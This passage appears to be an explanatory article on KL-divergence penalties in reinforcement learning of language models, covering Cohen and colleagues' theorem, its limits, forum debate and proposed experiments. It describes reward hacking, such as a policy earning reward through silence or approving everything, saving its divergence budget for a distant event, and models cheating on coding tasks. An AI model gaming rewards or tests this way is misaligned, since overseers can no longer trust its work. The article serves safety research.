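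The main drawback is that nobody knows how to build it for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues describe finding a workable approximation as an open problem. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis.

The required caution may also be extreme. If the shortest description of a person takes 1,000 bits, then $\alpha$ has to be around $2^{-1007}$ for 99% confidence, and the imitator would have to consider an enormous number of hypotheses. People would have to be available to answer its questions, and the policy might have to stop and wait for them. A policy that can never do what people might not do also can't achieve some of what a more capable system could. Cohen and colleagues aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman"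 and not catastrophic.

### How far the theorem applies to real training

Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of a neural network. They see it as an ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, and expect real systems to share more of its faults as they approach that ideal.

Limited computation may prevent the worst case. The modified programs in the proof have to work out a nearly optimal policy, which could take far more computation than a language model has available for each token. An imitator with limited computation would assign low probability to each clever move, so the divergence would keep rising. Behaviour that is easy to predict once it has begun, such as silence or approving everything, would add much less divergence, so the theorem is more worrying for simple ways of earning reward than for clever ones.

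Training also usually penalises divergence instead of setting a lifetime limit on it, and the penalty matters more in short episodes. Suppose a change in behaviour adds 35 nats of divergence once and then earns an extra 0.01 points per step. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 3.5 points, which takes 350 steps to recover. In an episode of 100 steps, the change earns only 1 point, less than the penalty, but over 10,000 steps it earns 100. Short episodes also prevent the policy from saving its permitted divergence for a distant event.

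This protection weakens as developers train models on longer tasks. It weakens further if they judge closeness to the prior by the average divergence per token, since 35 nats spread over 10,000 tokens is only 0.0035 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total divergence instead.

Others question whether staying close to human behaviour is the right aim. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. Another thinks that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too, so imitation may be no more limited than reward. A reply gives curing malaria as a counterexample, because people can recognise and reward the result even if they would never have taken some of the steps.

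Another commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Some defences against these attacks combine several views of the image at different scales. A similar penalty for language models might be based on whether an answer looks normal both token by token and in summary. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout" might be much less probable than each silent turn, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

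### How much developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues state in their abstract that all cutting-edge language models are "KL-regularized" to a predictive base policy. It is unclear from public evidence whether this is still true, because the companies that train the largest models rarely publish their full training objectives.

Open training runs show that developers at least track the divergence. To estimate it, they sample an answer, add up the log probabilities of its tokens under the policy and under the reference model, and subtract the second total from the first. If the totals are −40 and −52, the estimate is 12 nats. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The lecture shows it logged throughout a run of about a million episodes, in which the open model OLMo-2-7B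 learned from rewards that a program could verify. But logging the divergence doesn't itself affect training, so it isn't evidence that the objective includes a penalty.

It is also unclear how much the penalty has helped. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to satisfy their objectives, and that this seems less common in language models. The post considers three possible reasons: the models' size, their earlier training to imitate people, and the objectives that developers now use. Language models do still find such solutions, and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, models learned to cheat on coding tasks. To separate the three explanations, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with different values of $\beta$, including zero, and compare how often they cheat at the same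 level of reward. Repeating this with models of different sizes, and on both short and long tasks, would show whether the penalty becomes less useful as episodes get longer.
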